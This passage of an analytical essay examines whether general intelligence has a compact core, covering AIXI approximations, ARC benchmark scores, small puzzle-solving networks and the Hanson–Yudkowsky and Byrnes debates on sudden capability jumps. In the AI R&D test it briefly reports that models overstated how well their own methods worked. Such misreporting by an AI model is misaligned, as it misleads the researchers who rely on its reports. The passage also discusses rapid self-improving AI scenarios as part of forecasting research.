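Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner. Results barely changed in most games, but in one game the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. To win that game, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, stand up, and then open the correct door. In the other games, an accurate model mattered more than careful planning.

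The agent also depended on human choices. Veness and colleagues set its memory, planning depth and exploration rate separately for each game. They had to make it explore by moving at random, because working out when exploration is worthwhile, as AIXI does, takes too much computing. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

MC-AIXI-CTW is therefore a small program that runs on real hardware and applies one procedure to every game, but it lacks breadth. AIXI is general because it considers every program, and Veness and colleagues made their agent feasible by excluding nearly all of those programs.

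### Estimating the Legg–Hutter score

Nobody can compute the Legg–Hutter score, but it is an average, and people can estimate averages by sampling. Legg and Veness used this idea to create the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which they described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The test works as follows:

1. Write random programs in a very simple programming language, choosing one symbol at a time. Short programs then come up more often, roughly as the universal prior requires.
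2. Treat each program as an environment, and let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Average the agent's rewards over all the sampled programs.

The method doesn't need to calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, because the sampling itself applies the weights. The agents ranked in a sensible order, with one that acted at random doing worst, simple learning algorithms doing better, and MC-AIXI-CTW doing best.

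Like the score, the estimate depends on a reference machine, here the chosen programming language. It also reflects little of how an agent performs in complex environments. An environment whose program takes 20 bits comes up about once in a million draws, so a sample of 10,000 programs has about a 1 percent chance of including it. An agent can therefore do well on the test by mastering environments with very short programs. MC-AIXI-CTW ranked high although it could not handle a photograph, which fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that some machine-learning algorithms would outscore people on their measure.

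### Training networks on random programs

Since 2024, researchers have tried a different way to approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they ran large numbers of short random programs for a limited time and trained neural networks to predict each next symbol of the output. A network never sees the program, so it has to infer the kind of pattern from the first symbols.

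On such data, the predictor with the lowest possible average error is a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time. Training pushes the network towards that predictor. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network then makes each prediction almost immediately, although without any guarantee that it is right. Legg's short predictor, by contrast, would need 170 billion years to make its guess after 60 bits.

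Larger networks came closer to the ideal, and training on random programs improved their performance on other kinds of sequences. But transformers performed poorly on sequences longer than those they had trained on, so they had not learned fully general rules.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the theory of Solomonoff induction still holds when a network only approximates the ideal predictor. The theory's error bound applies to the ideal predictor, but real networks have limited capacity, and training never optimises them perfectly.

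A rough calculation shows that a network can be nearly perfect on average and still fail in almost any particular complex environment. Suppose a network needs on average 0.001 bits more than the ideal predictor to encode a sequence. A particular 20-bit program accounts for about one in a million of the training sequences, so the network could use around 1,000 extra bits to encode that program's output without raising the average above 0.001.

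These networks are still an unusually direct test of whether a short, feasible program can be a general learner. The programs that generate the training data and train the network are both short. The trained weights may take up many megabytes, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because those two programs and a random seed reproduce them. The data contains no human knowledge. So far the networks predict artificial sequences well, which is much less than general intelligence.

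### ARC puzzles

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in his 2019 paper as a test based on his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. For example, each input might contain several hollow blue rectangles, and each output might be the same grid with the largest rectangle filled in red. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. A grid can have up to 900 cells in ten colours, so guessing has almost no chance of success.

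Chollet meant the puzzles to require only Core Knowledge, such as ideas about objects and small numbers. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, points out that a question in written English would favour systems trained on huge amounts of text. Each puzzle uses a different rule, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a system in advance.

There have been three versions:

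- ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of grid puzzles that people usually find easy.
- ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Several rules may interact, or the meaning of a symbol may depend on its context.
- ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

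### The record of scores

For years, language models scored very low on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. Specialised entries in the 2024 contest did better, raising the best score from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 76 percent, and about 87 percent when it used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public training set.

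Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, but soon rose. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning contest score of 24 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models that scored above 90 percent between July and November 2026.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
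| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that refines its answers | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Not listed |
| March 2026 | All frontier models | ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | Not listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Not listed |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
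| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning preserved | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with reasoning preserved | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Not listed |

The two costs from December 2025 come from ARC Prize's analysis of that year's contest. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported the scores of under 1 percent and described the first two versions as already saturated.

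Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Contest scores have also risen quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, the best entry scored 72.56 percent.

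#### The effect of the software around the model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score.

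Newer models still show the gap. Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. The model's weights are the same in both set-ups, so a small amount of code can greatly improve performance, but only because a very large system already has the ability.

GPT-6 Astra also cost less to run when it played better. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6 percent for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent for $26,098 at the highest, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the highest setting it solved games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls.

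#### What the high scores measure

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The number of actions a player needs is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, because it is a rough count of the player's experience. On that part of his formula, the model is at least as efficient as people.

His formula also counts built-in knowledge, which the test controls only through the design of the games. A language model begins its first game with everything it learned from training, which may include ARC itself. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that one model's reasoning used the correct colours for ARC's numbered cells although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours, which suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles. A near-perfect score is good evidence of skill and of fast learning within a game, but it does not show how a model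 would rank on the full formula. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, also reports ARC Prize's view that saturating the test would not prove that a system is AGI.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan ahead. This is the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues proved a competent agent must have. The system that finds these compact rules is enormous.

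### Small systems that solve ARC puzzles

Other researchers have tried to solve ARC puzzles with tiny networks and almost no outside data. If ARC measures general intelligence, their success might look like evidence of a compact core.

#### CompressARC

Liao and Gu built CompressARC in 2025, and described it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. It has about 76,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learns nothing before it meets a puzzle. For each puzzle it starts a new network and proceeds as follows:

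1. Adjust the network until it reproduces all the grids that the puzzle reveals, including the new input.
2. Penalise every bit of information needed to specify the network and its inputs, so that the result is a short description of the puzzle.
3. Read off the grid that this description produces in the place of the missing answer.

CompressARC is based on the same idea as Solomonoff induction, that the shortest description of the known grids should also give the right answer for the unknown one. It gradually adjusts one network instead of searching through all programs, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

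CompressARC solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles and about 34 percent of the easier training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports a score of 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The network has built-in knowledge, because Liao and Gu designed it so that swapping colours or rotating a grid would not change how it processes a puzzle, and gave it operations suited to shapes that extend in a direction. Using the same idea on speech or tables would require designing another network.

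#### The two recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two connected modules, a slow one designed for planning and a fast one designed for details. Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on roughly 1,000 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters and applies one two-layer network repeatedly to improve a draft answer. She reported scores of about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025.

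On hidden puzzles, ARC Prize measured lower scores of 32 and 2 percent for HRM, and 40 and 6 percent for TRM. Each puzzle cost between one and about two dollars, including training.

Both systems train on many altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped and grids rotated or reflected. They also train on the example pairs from the puzzles they will be tested on, but not on the answers. Each puzzle has its own identifying code, and the network stores what it learns about the puzzle's rule under that code. A new puzzle therefore requires more training. This still counts as learning in Chollet's sense, but the learner is the whole training program rather than the small network it produces.

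Later experiments removed parts of these systems to see which ones mattered. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reported that:

- an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-module design
- repeatedly refining the answer made a large difference, especially during training
- training only on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles still gave about 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for the full training set

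The last result means that most of HRM's score came from fitting the particular puzzles on the test, with fairly little transfer from other puzzles.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found similar limits in TRM. Accuracy fell to zero when the experimenters replaced a puzzle's identifying code with a blank or random one. Voting among answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The trained model reached most of its final accuracy after the first round of refinement, so it gained little from the later rounds.

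In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly standard transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It matched the recursive models on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in a run that cost 67 cents, and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Special recursive machinery is apparently unnecessary at this level. Vakde also notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, so a system can learn the ideas it needs from a small, well-matched set of examples.

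#### A program search without a network

Case and Danger built a program-finder that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's grids, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects and symmetry. It scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 contest winner. Combined with that winner, a neural system, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that the two methods work better together than alone. This favours the ensemble hypothesis a little, because even within one puzzle format, no single method could do everything the others could.

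### What the small systems count against

None of these small systems can hold a conversation, write software or plan a journey. HRM and TRM also solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but only with a separately trained network for each. The best design depended on the task. A version of TRM without attention, the part of a network that relates distant positions to each other, solved 87 percent of very hard Sudokus but none of the mazes.

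This counts most heavily against using an ARC-AGI-1 score as a measure of general intelligence. Designers can build extra knowledge into a system even though the puzzles limit how much a solver needs. Training a system on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles, for example, teaches it that orientation and colour rarely matter, which is a good part of what it needs to know to solve them. The later versions are less vulnerable to this. TRM's score fell from 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1 to 6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that fills in grids cannot play ARC-AGI-3 without a redesign.

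Even ARC-AGI-2 may be difficult only temporarily. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the benchmark's public leaderboard in 2026, while the small systems had scored below 10 percent a year earlier.

The results count against Chollet's first test more than against his definition. The definition applies to a chosen range of tasks, so a system can score well on grid puzzles and badly on the range of tasks that people handle without contradicting it. But the results undermine the hope that one well-designed type of puzzle can stand in for that whole range. A system that learned many unrelated kinds of task with little data would be much stronger evidence of generality.

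The small systems provide little evidence for or against a compact core. Like the rule for Nim, they show only that a small mechanism can exploit the structure of a narrow set of problems. Their limits don't refute a compact core, because nobody would expect a program built for coloured grids to be generally intelligent, whether or not some other short program is.

CompressARC is the most suggestive case, because it applies one general principle and uses no training puzzles. But it does not meet the standard that a learner's code be a tiny fraction of the size of what it learns. Its 76,000 parameters take up about 300 kilobytes, which is only a few times the size of a program of one or two thousand lines, and it discards them after each puzzle.

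### Code, weights and data in large language models

Large language models are the broadest systems people have built, and their basic training code is short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT trains a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using about 300 lines of code to define the network and another 300 to train it. At 40 characters per line, that comes to 24 kilobytes.

The count leaves out the software libraries that the code calls, which contain millions of lines, but these mostly make it run faster. In 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, a complete program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a tiny language model without any libraries. It uses the same method but would be far too slow to train a useful model.

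The models that such code produces are much larger. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, and the amount of data used to train it. The model's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 30 million times the size of nanoGPT. The training text came to about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 terabytes.

The next table compares the systems. Developers rarely publish line counts, so those given in thousands are rough estimates.

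| System | Code | Information given or learned | Computing | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Thousands of lines | No game rules; settings chosen by hand; up to 5 million rounds per game | One workstation from around 2010 | Nine small games, learned separately |
| Networks trained on random programs | Thousands of lines | Only the outputs of random programs | Graphics processors for training, then quick predictions | Artificial sequences |
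| CompressARC | Thousands of lines | Symmetries of grids; one puzzle at a time; 76,000 parameters | 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card | Grid puzzles |
| HRM | Thousands of lines | About 1,000 puzzles and their altered copies; 27 million parameters | $1 to $2 per puzzle | Grid puzzles, Sudoku and mazes, trained separately |
| TRM | Thousands of lines | Similar data; 7 million parameters | About $2 per puzzle | Grid puzzles, Sudoku and mazes, trained separately |
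| GPT-2 copy trained with nanoGPT | 600 lines, plus libraries | About 9 billion tokens of text; 124 million parameters | About four days on eight processors | Continuing a text |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Full training code unpublished | About 15 trillion tokens; 405 billion parameters | About 4 × 10^25 operations | Many tasks in language, mathematics and programming |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Unpublished | $19,000 to $26,000 to play ARC-AGI-3 | Many tasks, including unfamiliar games |

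No system in the table is both broad and small in every respect. The broad systems have enormous amounts of learned content, but the core of their learning code stayed short. This supports the sense of "compact" in which a short learner runs on real hardware and acquires a great deal of content. These systems also give some support to the claim that the learner can be a single mechanism, because much the same procedure handles prose, program code and puzzles.

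A company that trains a frontier model uses far more than 600 lines of code, including software to filter data, coordinate thousands of processors and train the model further on chosen tasks and human judgements. Some of that code exists only for scale and convenience, but some contains knowledge about what the model should learn.

The more serious qualification is that people wrote the training data, which records the results of a lot of intelligent work. The training script does not gather this knowledge itself, as a child or a scientist would. It computes the weights from the data and some random numbers, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can be no greater than that of the script, the data and the random numbers combined. Nearly all of that total is data. A large language model fails the strict test for a short feasible program by a wide margin, because the test counts everything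 that people put in.

The trained model also contains a second learner. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of a new game from its observations during the game, using a procedure that training had stored in its weights. No training script was running, and the weights did not change. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* similarly describes training as building an inference procedure into the network. The fast learning that Chollet's definition is about therefore comes from the weights, which the short training script produced more slowly.

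Nobody has separated that inner procedure from the facts stored alongside it, so its size is unknown. It might be a small part of the weights that a programmer could write out in a few thousand lines of code. Or it might consist of many specialized methods that the model learned from its data, in which case the only compact part of a language model is the recipe for training it.

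## Judging whether a small core would produce a sudden jump

Even if general intelligence has a compact core, meaning a short learner that runs on affordable hardware, discovering it may not be a single insight that quickly unlocks broad practical capability. People might already have the core and be using it, or they might reach it through a long series of partial versions, each a little better than the last.

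AI Impacts gives a 2007 jump in chess programs as an example of a discontinuity. The jump was equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five across all of technology and knew of several other likely cases. It excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

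### The "one algorithm" argument

In the argument AI Impacts calls "one algorithm", intelligence is simple enough for people to discover in a few huge steps. One ground AI Impacts lists for it is that evolution produced intelligence fairly quickly. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, although little evolutionary time separates them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because natural selection was not selecting for science or engineering. AI Impacts infers that somebody who did select for such abilities could probably have produced a somewhat worse version of a human, with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The human advantage may also come largely from groups using language to pass on what their members discover.

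The prediction depends on whether people already have the algorithm. If nobody has found it, capability should jump when somebody does. If researchers have it and still lack AGI, they probably need more hardware, which usually improves gradually. Some people expect a jump even then, because small differences in human brain size seem to go with large differences in some abilities. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware improved ability that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time their systems reached any given level of ability.

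The core training code of large language models has stayed short, while their abilities have grown with more computing power, more data and a series of improvements. If that code is the compact core, people have already discovered it, and broad capability took years to follow.

AI Impacts argues that finding a missing algorithm for intelligence would probably not cause a sudden jump, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people have made 1,000 inventions as simple and valuable as the supposed algorithm, and that 20 of them caused a large jump. The next one would then have a 2 percent chance of doing so. One objection is that intelligence is unlike any earlier invention because it helps with every task. AI Impacts accepts that this would matter, but wants a strong reason to believe that intelligence is so unusual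 and did not know of one.

AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were both a strong reason to think intelligence is particularly simple, even among innovations, and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities. A better search of history might turn up that evidence. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced the collection of arguments for a jump by saying that she found none of them very compelling yet. She added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

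### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of insights

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a shared blog in 2008 and again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. A book collects the exchange. Hanson (2011) writes in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics.

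Hanson describes what would follow if insights were very powerful. A research team finds one and builds an AI around it. The AI finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, and rebuilds itself to use each one. Eventually it thinks so well that it can go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks. Fast chips and editable code do not count as insights here, because every competing team has them.

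Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were major. He also thought that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. He gave six reasons for thinking that powerful insights remained undiscovered, and Hanson answered each.

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others | Clever people may marry each other, abilities may support each other, or brain chemistry may vary; nothing suggests that people with high IQs have a different architecture |
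| Human reasoning has many specific failings | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will improve reliability without a new architecture |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated insights through culture, helped by language and free hands |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Neither can people with low IQs, and most animals refuse to take orders even when they understand them |
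| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in communication with each other, and no change to their brains |
| Researchers who work on general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

The replies show that Yudkowsky's evidence has other explanations, but Hanson's reply about chimpanzees partly supports him. Hanson says that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, and large benefits after that. So a modest change can produce a huge difference in results if it carries a species past that threshold, even without any deep insight into thinking.

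Hanson also had his own reasons to expect few powerful insights. Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. It also finds that widely useful innovations usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence is about as widely useful as anything can be. Humans, farming and industry each increased the rate of growth when they appeared, but none caused an immediate jump in the population the world could support. Older AI researchers told each other that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. And most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power.

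Since then, Hanson and Yudkowsky have each proved more accurate on different points. Hanson was more accurate about computing, since the past decade's advances have required far more of it than any desktop from 2008 could supply. He was also more accurate about knowledge, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he had been hopeful about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and learned systems have far surpassed it. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the generality of the learner, as one network design, the transformer, now handles text, images and speech.

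People who have revisited the debate disagree about who won, and especially about how many insights AI progress has required. One can describe GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, or as the same simple idea with much more computing power. Both descriptions are compatible with a small learner that gained its abilities gradually. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that the design is simple, and Hanson right that simplicity did not bring a jump.

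### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes does not think this record settles anything, because he thinks language models lack the real core. For example, he says they cannot found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects a single AI design to be as adaptable as the human brain, so that a copy could work out for itself how to do industrial design or operate an unfamiliar robot.

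In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that somebody could train such an AI to human level on something like one consumer graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, possibly within a single training run. The AI would not need to improve its own design for this to happen, although doing so could make the jump even faster.

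Byrnes expects most of the work on a brain-like learner to come before it does anything impressive. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits how capable it can become. A brain-like learner would have to become useful without that kind of imitation. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to skilled human level takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more.

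He also challenges anyone who expects a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He doesn't see what it could be, because adding neurons, increasing speed and running many copies would all be easy. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

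A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gives a good counterexample. Much of a modern language model also has a core simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, but getting from there to current systems still took many years of research. The commenter adds that developers could combine a new learner with imitation or with existing language models, which would make its arrival more gradual. Another commenter there cites the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. If so, the core Byrnes describes is largely in use already.

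Byrnes answered the point about years of research in a note he added in July 2026, which refers to his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He thinks people exaggerate the long tail of small improvements in language models. He attributes whatever tail exists to the models' dependence on data and computing, which he argues a brain-like learner would not share. His argument is consistent, but it depends on the properties of a learner that nobody has seen.

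One of his premises has become harder to defend since he wrote, because existing human knowledge is evidently not a firm limit for systems that began by imitating text. An internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. A better learner could still exist, but it would now have to exceed a higher level of ability to cause a jump.

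### Converting an insight into years

To compare a possible insight with ordinary progress, we need to know how fast ordinary progress is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing power when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

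A single gain in efficiency equals log(gain) / log(yearly factor) years of progress. For a hundredfold gain at sixfold a year, this is 2 / 0.778, or about 2.6 years. A ten-year discontinuity would need a gain of 6^10, or about 60 million.

The result depends heavily on the rate, for which Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. A factor of 1 means no progress, so any gain would be worth infinitely many years. The table compares several other estimates.

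| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Value of a hundredfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 6.2 years | 1,700 |
| Prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.22 | 3.9 years | 120,000 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6 | 2.6 years | 60 million |
| MIRI author's overall expectation | 20 | 1.5 years | 10 trillion |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 60 | 1.1 years | 6 × 10^17 |

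The 2.1 comes from a study of training methods by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 3.22 is one of several figures that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines. The two highest come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast later models match a level already reached. A commenter objected that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Comparing later models with an inefficient one makes progress look larger than it was.

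Efficiency is also only one source of progress, since developers keep buying more computing power. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale from all causes. By their formula, a hundredfold gain in efficiency adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units. That is about 1.4 years of progress at the frontier, and slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A jump equal to ten years of frontier progress would be 5.5 units, which would require efficiency to increase by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

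Byrnes's prediction can be converted to years in the same way. If a large training run in 2022 took roughly 10^25 operations, his learner would need 10^22. If a language model would need 10^30 operations to match it, the gain is 10^8, or about ten years at sixfold a year. If no language model could ever match it, as he believes, the gain is infinite and can't be converted to years.

### How large real insights have been

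The best candidate for a single large insight in recent AI is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads a text one piece at a time while keeping a running memory. An earlier estimate held that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gain came from by removing innovations from small models and measuring the loss. They could account for a gain of about 3,360:

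- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of computing between the size of the network and the amount of data contributed a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6.

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the improvement to many small changes. If the new figures are right, a few innovations produced most of it, as Yudkowsky would expect.

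At sixfold a year, the transformer's 352-fold gain in efficiency equals 3.3 years of progress. But AI Impacts compares a jump with the progress that came before it, and the transformer raised the average rate. The other innovations improved efficiency about 9.5-fold in eleven years, or 1.23-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's gain equals 29 years of progress. By this comparison, language modelling has already had a large discontinuity in efficiency. AI Impacts says one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more.

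The transformer's efficiency advantage grows with the amount of computing used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and reached 352 over the next six years, as companies built larger systems. The first transformer was a translation program, so a big jump in efficiency did not immediately bring broad practical capability. The large figures are extrapolations, because the biggest networks in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters.

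The dependence on scale also weakens a thought experiment that favours Yudkowsky, in which researchers in 2008 receive the transformer paper without any modern chips and get far with it. The insight would have helped them much less without the hardware. At 10^15 operations, a tiny training run, all the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of only about eightfold over an LSTM.

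Later insights look smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 31 million on more powerful chips. The elevenfold saving came from several innovations and would be worth about 1.3 years of progress. The most important of these innovations work best at scale, as the transformer does.

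Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models such as o3 was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, or about 1.3 years of progress, though these models cost more to run. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled from April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, this acceleration began several months before reasoning models became common, and their method often detects accelerations in artificial data that contain none. If the new approach did cause the acceleration, it sped up progress over many months rather than producing a single leap.

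#### A large total from unknown parts

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 in 2024, so these far more capable models used at most two and a half times as much compute.

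This is strong evidence that better methods can greatly increase what a given amount of computing achieves, but the gain could come from one big insight or from hundreds of small ones. Part of it may not come from insight into learning at all. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress usually includes better training data. Better data improves what a learner acquires without changing the learner itself.

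#### Machines that look for insights

Small insights could also produce something like a jump if they came fast enough. A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* suggested that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights a week. If ten times as many insights meant ten times as much progress, one year would bring ten years' progress, which is the 60-millionfold gain. But later insights might be harder to find, and researchers need computing power to test each one. Such a jump would not depend on a compact core, though an AI that was good at research might also find such a core sooner.

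In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique that matched the gains from a recent human-invented one they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the technique.

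The test covers only one technique, so it gives a rough idea of current ability. It also differs from the discovery of the 3-SAT algorithm, because a proof can settle whether an algorithm works, whereas testing a training method takes expensive experiments whose results are easy to misread. The models' reports overstated how well their methods had worked. Testing the core of a general learner would probably be more like testing a training method.

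### What a count of years leaves out

An efficiency gain that looks modest when measured in years of progress can still matter a great deal if it moves a system past a threshold. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply when a model's capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. On a fairly steep benchmark, with a slope of 5 in their formula, a model 0.5 units below the benchmark's difficulty would score about 8 percent. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would raise that score to about 79 percent, although the same gain equals only 1.4 years of progress at the frontier.

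Long tasks have even sharper thresholds. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without an error only 0.6 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Someone who wanted an AI to run a business entirely on its own might see AI go from useless to useful within a single generation.

AI Impacts has a reasonable answer to most cases of this kind. If a new ability were important, some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. Such measures rarely jump, because people usually find partial uses for imperfect technology. An AI that makes an error every 20 steps can still be useful if a person checks its work. The answer is weaker where partial success is worth nothing, or where people suddenly no longer have to check every step.

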